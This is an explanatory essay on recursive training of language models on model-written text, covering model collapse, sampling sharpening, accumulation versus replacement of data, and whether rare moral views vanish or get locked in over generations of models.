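# Recursive training on model-generated text and the narrowing of represented values

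## What does it mean for represented values to narrow?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train these models on very large collections of text. People wrote nearly all of that text at first, but models now write a growing share. Companies generate text to train on, and people publish model-written pages that end up in later training sets. Researchers call this process recursive training. Models can also influence later models through the public. People ask chatbots about politics and how to treat each other, and some may change their minds. What they then write or tell developers helps shape the next models.

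Texts contain conflicting views about right and wrong, so a model trained on them will express different moral and political views in certain proportions, which make up its value profile. The worry is that each pass through either loop favours the common answers, until minority views disappear from models and perhaps from public life, while the outlook of the first widely used models persists.

Suppose that many texts discuss whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare the patient distress, and that 90% answer "never", 9% answer "yes, if the lie is kind", and 1% answer "only if the patient asked in advance to be spared". These answers and their shares form a distribution. The rare answers are its tail, which certainly includes the 1% and, for some purposes, the 9% as well.

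### How developers make a model, and where model-written text enters

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) until it predicts each token well from the ones before it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model and uses the term post-training for the later work of refining it for particular uses.

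Model-written text can enter training data through the open web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that feeds many training sets, and corrected the results for the detectors' error rates. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with enough text to judge contained text that a model had written or revised, up from near zero before 2022. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. These figures measure authorship, which is only a loose guide to whose values a page expresses, because a page that a person wrote and a model polished counts in full even if every opinion on it is the person's own. Developers also filter and reweight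 what they crawl, so the share in training data may differ.

Developers also add model-written text deliberately. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) a pre-training corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic, meaning generated by a model. The synthetic data includes reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems, 259 million programming tasks, and texts that display habits such as planning or weighing alternatives. The team left most of it unverified, arguing that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of useful tokens. It was more worried about repetition, because synthetic text at this scale easily falls into a few patterns. The team therefore varied its prompts along many independent attributes and then checked how far the corpus would compress, since repetitive text compresses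 better. A corpus could pass that check even if every text that touched on a moral question gave the same answer.

Many developers now add a middle stage, called mid-training, that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose mid-training text was about 80% synthetic and split roughly equally between Korean and English.

Post-training turns a program that continues text into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training makes the answers a rater chose more probable and the rejected ones less so, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that score well on some test. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early version of this process, in which hired labelers wrote the demonstrations and ranked the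 outputs. The paper states that the model was aligned to the preferences of those labelers, and indirectly to those of the researchers, who wrote the labeling instructions. It does not claim that either group was the right source of preferences.

Models have since taken over much of the labelers' work. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model with openly available training data that went through the same sequence of fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of the preference pairs, one model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one, so a rule of thumb about which model is better replaced a human rater's judgment. The training data still includes people's words. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that about 302,000 of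 the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

In January 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced a new constitution for Claude, a document that sets out the values the company wants its models to have. According to the post introducing it, Claude uses the constitution to write conversations, write answers that fit those values, and rank possible answers, all of which can be used to train later Claude models. The company's alignment researchers have also trained a base model on model-written documents, which Anthropic says include fictional stories and texts about who Claude is. The volume of synthetic text is therefore a poor guide to its effect on values. A small set of rankings made to fit a constitution may shape a model's moral views more than a far larger body of worked mathematics and code.

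The last stage is sampling, which happens whenever someone asks a question. The trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a model has learned the distribution of answers to the doctor question perfectly, and each answer is a single token for simplicity, then in 1,000 draws it will produce "never" about 900 times, "if kind" about 90 times and "only if asked" about 10 times. Operators can change these shares with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.990, 0.0099 and 0.0001 after squaring and rescaling, so the 1% view now appears about once in 8,000 answers. The model itself is unchanged, and a temperature of 1 would restore the old shares.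 But if someone trains the next model on the low-temperature answers, its training data will contain the three answers in shares of about 99%, 1% and 0.01%.

### Training text, answers and people

Values can be represented in the text a model trains on, the answers it gives, and the views people hold. A change in one of these is weak evidence about the others.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured political views in training text and in models' answers separately. They used models to classify samples of the training documents by political lean and by stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They then gave the trained models 239 statements from European voting-advice applications, each in many wordings, and collected 2,160 answers per statement. Left-leaning documents outnumbered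 right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in Olmo 3's pre-training text and by 6.28 to 1 in its supervised fine-tuning data. Across model-dataset pairs, the stances in the text and in the answers had an average correlation of 0.88.

That is a strong association, though it rests on eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues say that it does not establish cause. It also provides almost no evidence about narrowing, because a correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their scale. If a model exaggerated every lean in its training text by the same factor, so that a 60–40 split became 70–30 and a 70–30 split became 90–10, the correlation would be perfect even though the minority share on each issue had shrunk.

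Shares of text are an even less direct measure of people's own views, because some groups write and publish far more than others. In the invented example, a view found in 1% of texts could be held by 15% of the population, if those people seldom publish or do so in languages that the training set mostly leaves out. An essay written with a chatbot's help also doesn't prove that its author believes what it says. The researcher Andrew Peterson uses "knowledge collapse" for a narrowing of what people know and look for once they rely on AI output, which could happen without changing their moral views.

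### Vanishing, shrinking and shifting

"Narrowing" can also refer to three different changes within any one of these places: a rare view can disappear, the spread of views can shrink, or the average view can shift.

We can see that these are separate by scoring the three answers on how readily they permit the lie: 0 for "never", 5 for "only if asked in advance", and 10 for "yes, if kind". The numbers are arbitrary. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures their spread.

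| Case | Never | Only if asked | If kind | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 1% | 9% | 0.95 | 8.3 |
| A rare view vanishes | 90.5% | 0% | 9.5% | 0.95 | 8.6 |
| The spread shrinks | 85% | 11% | 4% | 0.95 | 5.8 |
| The average moves | 9% | 1% | 90% | 9.05 | 8.3 |

In the second row, the conditional answer is permanently lost, but the average is unchanged and the variance rises slightly because the lost view lay between the other two. In the third row, every view survives and the average is unchanged, but opinions are less spread out. In the last row, a large majority becomes a small minority, though no view is lost and the spread does not shrink.

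A test that places models on a left–right axis reports an average, which can stay the same while views disappear. A diversity score can rise while this happens. Researchers therefore have to show each of the three changes separately, even though they often occur together. In the low-temperature example, the average falls to about 0.1, the variance falls to about 1, and the conditional answer almost disappears.

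The usual term, "model collapse", does not help much because different papers use it for different things. It refers to a progressive loss of information about the original data over rounds of training on model output. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) call any mismatch between human text and generated text a distribution shift, and use "collapse" only for harmful shifts, such as losses of quality or diversity. By that definition, a change in political lean is a shift but not necessarily a collapse.

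### The argument in four steps

The fear that early models will fix the values of later ones can be set out as follows.

1. Models lose rare views.
2. People take up what models tell them.
3. Developers draw later models, and later alignment targets (the human views that they try to match), from those people.
4. So the value profile of the first models persists.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe much the same feedback loop, in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people, and learn them again in reinforced form. They fear this will lead to lock-in, where one set of beliefs stays dominant and the alternatives fade. They also point out that earlier studies mostly tested how AI influences people and left out how people influence AI in return, and that much of the evidence came from laboratories.

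Showing that models lose rare views requires value profiles from successive generations, where a generation is one round of training a model and using its output to train the next. The mix of human and model-written training text should resemble what developers use. The sample of answers must be large, because a view that a model expresses once in 100 answers will be missing from a batch of ten about nine times out of ten. It takes about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A model may also stop giving a view unprompted but still be able to express it. For example, a model that always answers "never" may still explain the other two positions well when a user asks for them. Results on grammar or accuracy don't show whether a model has stopped giving rare views or whether it can still explain them.

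Finding out whether people adopt what models say requires randomized experiments that compare people who used a model with people who did not, and that ask for their views afterwards, in private and without the assistant. Usage figures establish only exposure. For example, Ceron and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Luettgau and colleagues that about 13% of eligible UK voters may have used chatbots to help decide how to vote, but that figure does not show how many votes or convictions changed. Persuasion also does not always narrow a group's views. If a chatbot persuades some of the "never" camp to give the conditional answer, the group becomes more varied.

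The path from people back to models is mostly documented, because it depends on what developers do. WildChat is one example, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes another. The company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four model-written answers to each of several value-laden prompts. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec (its written statement of how its models should behave) and adopted some changes. Participants could also explain their choices and write their own criteria. But the exercise concentrated on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI left their disagreements, where a view held by 1% would have appeared, for future research. None of this shows that models had already shaped what participants thought, which the third step also requires.

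Models can also influence later models without changing anyone's mind. Later models can be trained on text that earlier models wrote, and earlier models can give opinions about the target, as when Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude for input while writing Claude's constitution. Later models could therefore inherit early values even if people proved hard to influence. The second and third steps would then fail, but something like the conclusion might still hold for models, though not for the public.

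Persistence is the hardest of the four to establish, and it does not follow from the other three. Establishing it takes observations over a long period and some sign that attempts to bring back alternatives failed. So far, there has been a fair amount of deliberate revision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a document that has changed substantially since its first version in 2024, partly in response to public feedback, and Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with a constitution of a different kind. Qiu and colleagues name other forces that work against lock-in, including people's fact-checking efforts and sources of model ability that do not depend on human input, but they leave open how these interact with the loop. Establishing persistence also requires a comparison with a world without the loop, because if "never" is still the usual answer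 to the doctor question in thirty years, the reason may be that people kept thinking about it and still agreed.

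## Why do rare views disappear when a model learns from its own output?

A rare view can drop out of training text in two ways. If developers train a model on a random sample of an earlier model's answers, the sample may contain none that express the view. The view also becomes rarer whenever the sampling method favours common answers, an effect known as sharpening. Random loss is slow when there is plenty of text on the question, but sharpening can remove a view within a few generations of models, however much text there is. The best-known experiment on model collapse involved both effects.

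### The first studies of model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, brought the idea to wide attention. It divides model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution, so it might stop giving the 1% answer to the doctor question. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that looks little like the original and often has much less spread, so it might answer "never" every time.

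The paper traces collapse to three kinds of error:

- **Statistical approximation error** is the main one. Each model trains on a finite sample, and any sample can miss something.
- **Functional expressivity error** arises when a model's form is too simple for the data. Suppose a model could only represent opinions on the doctor question as a single bell curve along the 0-to-10 scale. It would produce many answers around 2 or 3, which nobody had given, even if it had unlimited text to learn from.
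- **Functional approximation error** comes from the training procedure, for example from a bias in the algorithm that adjusts the model.

With unlimited samples and flawless training, a model too simple to represent the data would distort it only once, because its successors could copy the simplified distribution exactly. Sampling error, by contrast, accumulates because each generation draws a new finite sample.

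The simplest case is a one-dimensional Gaussian, a bell curve that its mean and variance describe completely. Suppose we draw a fixed number of points from the curve, estimate the mean and variance from them, use those estimates to define a new curve, and repeat. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. The mean takes a random step in each generation, and the steps get smaller as the curve narrows, so in a single run the mean settles away from its original value.

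Because the variance estimate is unbiased, each new variance equals the last on average. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the expected variance stays constant even though every run eventually collapses. Suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall together multiply the variance by 0.75, and ten of each multiply it by about 0.06. The average over all runs stays at its starting value only because a few runs have very large variances.

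This takes a long time if the samples are large. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of generations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of points per generation. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, simulated the Gaussian with samples of 100 to 10 million points and found large drifts mainly with samples below 100,000. It also fitted a mixture of two bell curves to 1,000 points at a time. The fit was badly distorted by generation 50 and had shrunk almost to a point by generation 2,000, which is far more generations than language models have gone through. None of this is specific to language. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (Borji, 2024) repeatedly fitted and resampled simple distributions and concluded that the reported outcomes are a statistical phenomenon.

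In their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of human-written Wikipedia text. They cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a new data set of the same size, which they used to train the next model. They repeated this process for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

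Each model's score was its perplexity on human-written test text, which measures how badly the model predicts that text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the human text had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, for five passes through the data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second setting, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and perplexity rose only slightly. However, those models trained for ten passes instead of five, so the human text was not the only difference between the two settings.

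Later models also generated more of the sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. To test whether this kind of repetition caused the collapse, the researchers penalised it, and perplexity was double the original.

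These findings are about model quality, and the experiment did not measure views of any kind. Shumailov and colleagues do point out that rare events often concern marginalised groups and so matter for fairness. They use "first mover advantage" to mean that developers who collected web text early have cleaner data, not that the values of early models prevail.

The experiment also can't show how much of the loss was due to chance. The models wrote their text using five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and discards the rest. This is a form of sharpening, and it would remove rare text even if the samples were infinitely large. The doctor question lets us calculate the effects of chance and sharpening separately.

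### Loss by chance

Suppose a model has learned the shares of 90%, 9% and 1% perfectly, and its developers sample *n* answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The next model learns exactly the shares in that sample, and each later model learns in the same way from the answers of the model before it. Each answer in the first sample has a 99% chance of giving a view other than "only if asked in advance", so the probability that this view is missing from the whole sample is 0.99^*n*. This is 37% for 100 answers and about 0.004% for 1,000. Once the view is missing from a sample, it cannot return, because later models learn only from earlier models' answers.

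A view that survives one round can still disappear in the next. In a sample of 100, the 1% view might appear once, three times or not at all, and the next round starts from whatever share it got. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses this process for a simple next-token model. It proves that the process always ends in "total collapse", where one token has all the probability, and that each token's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting share. For the doctor question, "never" ends up as the only answer with probability 90%, "if kind" with probability 9%, and "only if asked" with probability 1%.

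Sampling at a temperature of 1 does not systematically raise or lower any answer's share, so a view that starts at 1% has an expected share of 1% in every generation. Its share must eventually reach either 0% or 100%, and the average can stay at 1% only if the view reaches 100% in one run out of a hundred and disappears in the other 99. A researcher who averaged many runs would therefore find the view at 1% throughout and could miss that almost every individual model had lost it.

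Diversity falls on average. It can be measured as the probability that two randomly chosen answers differ, which starts at 1 − (0.90² + 0.09² + 0.01²), or about 18%. Seddik and colleagues show that the expected value of this probability is multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* in each generation, where *n* is the number of answers in the training sample. It shrinks because the new model can only repeat answers from that sample. Two draws from the model trace back to the same sampled answer with probability 1/*n*, and then they cannot differ. Diversity halves in about 69 generations with 100 answers per generation, and in about 693 with 1,000.

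Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift. In a small, isolated population, a gene variant that neither helps nor harms its carriers becomes more or less common at random, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. Eventually either everyone carries it or nobody does. The sampled answers correspond to copies of the gene, and *n* to the number of copies in the population. Migrants can bring a lost variant back, and human-written text can likewise bring back a lost view. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes keeping some human-written text in the training data as a simple remedy.

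Seddik and colleagues derive lower and upper limits for the average time drift takes to cause total collapse. For the doctor question with 100 answers per generation, the limits are 28 and about 1,800 generations. The range is wide, but in the paper's simulations the time grew roughly in proportion to *n*, as the lower limit does.

The rare view usually disappears well before total collapse. Suresh and colleagues show that its survival depends mainly on how many texts express it, and much less on what share of all texts they make up. If λ of the original texts express a rare view, the probability that it survives *k* generations is about 1 − exp(−λ*g*), where *g* is between 1/*k* and 3/*k*. The formula predicted well how many distinct tokens survived in simple statistical models of wikitext2 that generated a million tokens per generation.

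For the doctor question, the formula gives a view that appears in 10 of 1,000 texts an 82% chance of surviving ten generations and a 50% chance of surviving about 27. If the view appears in 10,000 of a million texts, its chance of survival doesn't fall to 50% until roughly 29,000 generations. A view that thousands of texts express is therefore unlikely to disappear quickly by chance alone.

The relevant number, though, is how many texts deal with the question, which may be small even in an enormous training set. Seddik and colleagues point out that in their model, if there are very many contexts, each has few samples and can collapse quickly. A dispute within a small religious community might appear in only a few dozen texts.

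However, their theory treats every context separately, so the model learns nothing about one from another, whereas real language models generalise. If a model's training text never mentions a patient asking to be spared bad news, it may still include people who decline the results of a genetic test, and the model may be able to work out the conditional answer from that. The model also gives a small probability to sentences it has never seen. Counting only the texts on a single question therefore exaggerates the risk, while counting the whole training set understates it.

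Seddik and colleagues also ran the loop with a small GPT-2-style language model, trained character by character on a file of Shakespeare. They treated this model as the true distribution and trained each successor the same way. The successors' predictions moved further from the first generation's over time when they learned only from generated text, but stayed stable when real text was mixed in. This fits the theory, but distance from the first generation measures any kind of change, and a model's predictions can change a lot without losing rare continuations.

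### Loss by sharpening

Now suppose the developers sample at a temperature of 0.7. For simplicity, the temperature here applies to whole answers, with an exponent of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If each new model learns the sharpened shares perfectly and its developers also sample at 0.7, the shares change as follows.

| Generation | Never | If kind | Only if asked | "Only if asked" per million answers |
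|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 96.3% | 3.6% | 0.16% | about 1,600 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% | about 100 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.12% | 0.0002% | about 2 |

In the fourth generation, the expected number of conditional answers per million is below 0.01. The view would probably survive thousands of generations under chance alone, but here it is gone after four, and a larger sample would delay this very little. The loss also speeds up, because each generation sharpens shares that the last one had already sharpened. "Never" is at first 90 times as common as the conditional answer, then about 620 times, then about 9,700 times.

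Nucleus sampling, another common setting, keeps only the most probable options, taking as many as it needs to reach a chosen total probability, and discards the rest. If the total is 95%, "never" falls short at 90%, so the software adds "if kind" at 9% and drops the remaining 1% answer in the first generation. The shares become 90.9% and 9.1%, and they stay there in every later generation because the same rule keeps both answers. With a total of 85%, only "never" would remain.

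Both calculations treat an answer as a single unit, but the software applies these settings to one token at a time. Sharpening therefore favors common wording, which may or may not match common views. Suppose that the "never" answers begin in 90 different ways, each with a probability of 1%, while all the "if kind" answers begin with the same stock phrase. At a temperature of 0.7, the share of "if kind" then rises from 9% to about 20%, because its opening is the most common one. Sharpening could thus help a minority view that is usually phrased the same way, at the expense of a majority view that is phrased in many ways. Finding out whether this happens in practice requires measuring the views themselves.

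Developers can control how much sampling sharpens a model's output, that is, how much it favors common answers. At a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, sampling loses rare answers only by chance. A temperature above 1 makes rare answers more common, but developers have reasons to avoid high temperatures, such as the extra mistakes they produce. Raters who prefer common answers can also have a sharpening effect.

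### Falling diversity in generated text

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for this kind of narrowing in the language of generated text. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a larger version of the model Shumailov and colleagues used, on three tasks: summarising news articles (about 307,000 human-written training texts), completing the abstracts of scientific papers (about 41,000), and writing stories from short prompts (about 273,000). For each task, the first model learned from the human texts, and each of the next five learned only from the previous model's output. Every model started from a fresh copy of OPT-350M.

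The researchers measured diversity in several ways. Two of the measures are the proportion of distinct words in a text of fixed length and the proportion of distinct three-word sequences. A third compares the grammatical structure of sentences. A fourth converts sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and averages the distances between them. All scores are percentages, and higher means more diverse.

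| Text | Distinct words | Distinct three-word sequences | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, human | 7.36 | 81.1 | 3.17 | 46.6 |
| News, model 1 | 5.99 | 68.5 | 1.65 | 47.2 |
| News, model 6 | 3.66 | 49.2 | 0.82 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts, human | 3.09 | 75.0 | 4.52 | 40.4 |
| Abstracts, model 1 | 2.06 | 48.3 | 3.80 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts, model 6 | 1.69 | 29.5 | 4.10 | 37.1 |
| Stories, human | 2.23 | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
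| Stories, model 1 | 0.84 | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| Stories, model 6 | 0.61 | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

Vocabulary and phrasing became less varied in all three tasks. Guo and colleagues conclude that variety fell most in stories, the most open-ended task. Relative to the human scores, this is true only of distinct words. Variety in sentence structure fell most in the news summaries, and variety in three-word sequences fell most in the abstracts.

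Some of the loss occurs before any recursion. Model 1 had learned only from human text, so any gap between its output and the human texts comes from the model and the sampling settings. In the stories, the score for three-word sequences fell by about 26 points at this stage and by only about 6 over the next five models. For sentence structure, however, most of the loss came after models began to learn from generated text.

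Sharpening probably contributed a good deal. The stories were sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9, and the other two tasks used stricter settings, with a temperature of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.1 for news. Guo and colleagues argue that such settings influence diversity but don't determine it. But each task had its own settings, so comparing the tasks can't separate the effect of sampling from the effect of the task.

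They also tried two changes on the story task. First, they used a filter to discard the 20% of generated texts it rated least acceptable as English, and diversity fell considerably more. They suggest that such filters favour common, less inventive writing. Second, they added fresh human stories in each round, equal to 10% of their human data, but this helped only slightly.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to moral views, and it hardly changes. Guo and colleagues infer that training on generated text affects form more than content. This does not show that rare views survived, because the column measures an average distance between sentences, which would scarcely move if one story in a hundred defended an unusual moral position and then none did. They also report that the sentences within a text became less coherent, and a text that jumps between topics can score well on diversity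 of meaning. The study is good evidence that phrasing narrows, but it does not establish what happens to the positions that the texts express.

### Predicting which rare cases vanish

The theory gives the odds for an idealised model, but real models differ from it. Running a full chain of generations for every possible mix of data would take a lot of computation. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) forecast the result of six rounds of retraining from tests that each cover only one round.

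In their main experiments, each model trains on 128 examples, a mix of fresh real data and output from the previous model. The researchers add random noise to some or all of the generated examples. They then track a rare group within the data and a core of that group's most typical members. A chain of models counts as a failure if the core's share after six rounds is less than half its share in the original data.

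The forecast links two steps six times to predict the probability of failure. The first step uses a model's output shares to calculate the exact probability of each possible number of rare examples in the next training set. The second step estimates how a model responds to that number. To measure this, the researchers trained many separate models for one round on sets with different numbers of rare examples and recorded what each one produced. They fixed the predictions before running the chains that tested them.

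On simple two-dimensional data, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten types of model. The error for the tenth was 16.4 points because its behaviour changed from round to round, which single-round tests could not capture. In one setting, with 40 real examples out of 128 and a rare group that began at 5%, the researchers predicted failure in 25.6% of chains and observed it in 26.4%. When they concentrated the same total noise variance in a quarter of the generated examples, the observed failure rate rose to 52.4%, again close to the prediction.

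The rarest groups did not fail most often. In the setting where the 5% group failed in 26.4% of chains, a group that began at 0.6% failed in only 2.5%. This is probably because noise pushes some majority examples into the region where the researchers look for the rare group. When a group is tiny, a few of these examples are enough to keep its measured share up, even if its real members have disappeared.

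Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with small pictures of clothes and accessories. After six rounds, an image classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags. The share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level, but this loss was not visible in the category's overall share.

The same could happen to a count of moral views. A model might keep giving answers that a classifier files under "only if asked in advance", but replace the reasoning that defines the position, that patients may waive their right to the truth, with vague remarks about respecting the patient's wishes. The measured share would still be 1% even though the view had disappeared. This is an analogy, since Zhang and colleagues did not test text. Their method also requires someone to specify the rare group and its core in advance, which is easier for bags than for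 moral positions that few people have written down.

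## Does keeping human text in the training data prevent the loss?

Keeping human text prevents the worst outcomes. Average quality stays stable when each model trains on the original data plus everything that earlier models wrote, but it keeps falling when each generation's output replaces the old data. Even when average quality is stable, a rare view's share can shrink greatly, and the researchers who have done most to calm fears of model collapse still expect models to lose some of the rarest content.

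### Replacement and accumulation

Most early collapse experiments used replacement, in which each model trained only on its predecessor's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) thought this unrealistic, since existing text stays on the web when a new model comes out. They compared replacement with accumulation, which adds each generation's output to the original data and all earlier output.

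Their main experiment used TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. They trained a small language model on it, sampled a new collection of the same size, and trained a fresh model on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. Then they repeated the process. They scored each model by its loss on held-out stories (the natural logarithm of perplexity), where lower is better.

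| Model and sampling temperature | First model | Fourth model, accumulation | Fourth model, replacement | Tenth model, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters), 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters), 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2 (126 million parameters), 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

In the first row, replacement raises perplexity from about 6 to about 18 by the tenth model. In the second, where the researchers sampled at a low temperature, replacement raises it to about 19,000. Accumulation leaves perplexity slightly below its starting value in every row.

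Accumulation also gives later models more text, which could explain the improvement by itself. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a version of replacement in which the training set grew at the same rate but the latest model wrote all of it. The fourth GPT-2 model then had a loss of 2.18, better than under ordinary replacement but still worse than the first model's. More text alone therefore does not make up for losing the original data.

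However, the original data in this experiment was TinyStories, which was written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than by people. That is reasonable for a test of whether models drift from their starting point. But simple children's stories by two models contain few rare moral views, so there were few to lose.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result with linear regression, where the mathematics is exact. We fit a linear formula to noisy data, use the fitted formula to generate new noisy data, and repeat. Suppose that each round supplies *T* data points, that the formula has *d* inputs, and that the noise has variance σ². The expected error after *n* rounds is then:

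- under replacement, σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*
- under accumulation, σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The formula for the error under replacement comes from earlier work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times its first value under replacement and about 1.55 times under accumulation, where it can never exceed π²/6 (about 1.64) times that value. Under accumulation, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fitted formula a tenth as far as it would under replacement. Because the error is a squared distance, the batch contributes a hundredth as much.

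### How far the reassurance extends

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), a group with many of the same members, then tested accumulation in the three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, they repeatedly fitted bell curves, estimated smooth densities from scattered points, and fine-tuned language models. For the language models, they used Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and began with about 12,500 examples from a data set for teaching models to follow instructions. Replacement led to collapse in all three settings, and accumulation avoided it.

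For a one-dimensional bell curve, they calculated that under accumulation the expected variance settles at sin(*x*)/*x* times its original value, where *x* is π/√*n* and *n* is the number of points per generation. That comes to 84% of the original variance for 10 points, 98.4% for 100, and 99.8% for 1,000. Under replacement, the variance in every run eventually shrinks to zero.

Full accumulation needs more computing power each round because the training set keeps growing. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise, in which all the data stays in a pool but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. Test loss rose more than under full accumulation but less than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. They found the same ordering in five settings, including pre-training on TinyStories.

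This compromise can leave a rare human answer on a small topic out of most models' training data. Suppose the pool starts with 100 human answers to the doctor question, one of them "only if asked", and each model adds 100 more. After nine models, a random subset of 100 has only a 10% chance of including that human answer. The answer stays in the pool permanently, so a later model may learn it again, which could not happen under replacement.

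Keeping the original data does not always prevent the loss. Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss an image experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which quality fell quickly even though the researchers kept the old data. The failure seems to have occurred only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as all the data accumulated so far. At that rate, the original data falls to a third of the total after one round and under 4% after three. If each round added only as much synthetic data as there was original data, the original would still make up 25% after three rounds.

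Theorists have looked for the conditions under which accumulation works. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the model that makes the training data most probable. Pre-training works on the same principle. The paper's result is one of several that support mixing real and synthetic data, but Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, also cite it as showing that avoiding collapse requires regularity conditions even when data accumulates. These are technical assumptions about the model and the data, and a proof that relies on them does not show that a large language model satisfies them.

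Zhang and Chen identify another limit in prediction problems with thousands of possible inputs, where a screening step chooses which inputs the final model may use. If earlier models supply the labels that guide the screening, it can discard inputs that matter, and no later fitting can recover them. Accumulation helps only if the relevant inputs still rank above the irrelevant ones in the pooled data. A larger sample measures the ranking more precisely, but it can't correct a ranking that has reversed. Their experiments used gene-expression data, so applying this to text is an analogy. Still, a developer who lets a model choose training documents faces a similar problem, because human text expressing a rare view can help preserve that view only if the model selects it.

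Models also learn from one another. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each source of data to each model that learns from it. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. Whether a model collapses depends on the shape of the network. A model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does a model that learns from both a stable source and that collapsing model. If all of a model's data traces back to stable sources, its error stays under control over any number of rounds, even if natural data reaches it only through other models.

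A stable source need not be human, though. In this framework, a model trained once and never updated also counts because it does not drift, even if its answers already leave out the 1% view. Wu and colleagues also assume that every model is meant to learn the same target population, which is hard to reconcile with communities that disagree about right and wrong.

### Disagreements about the word "collapse"

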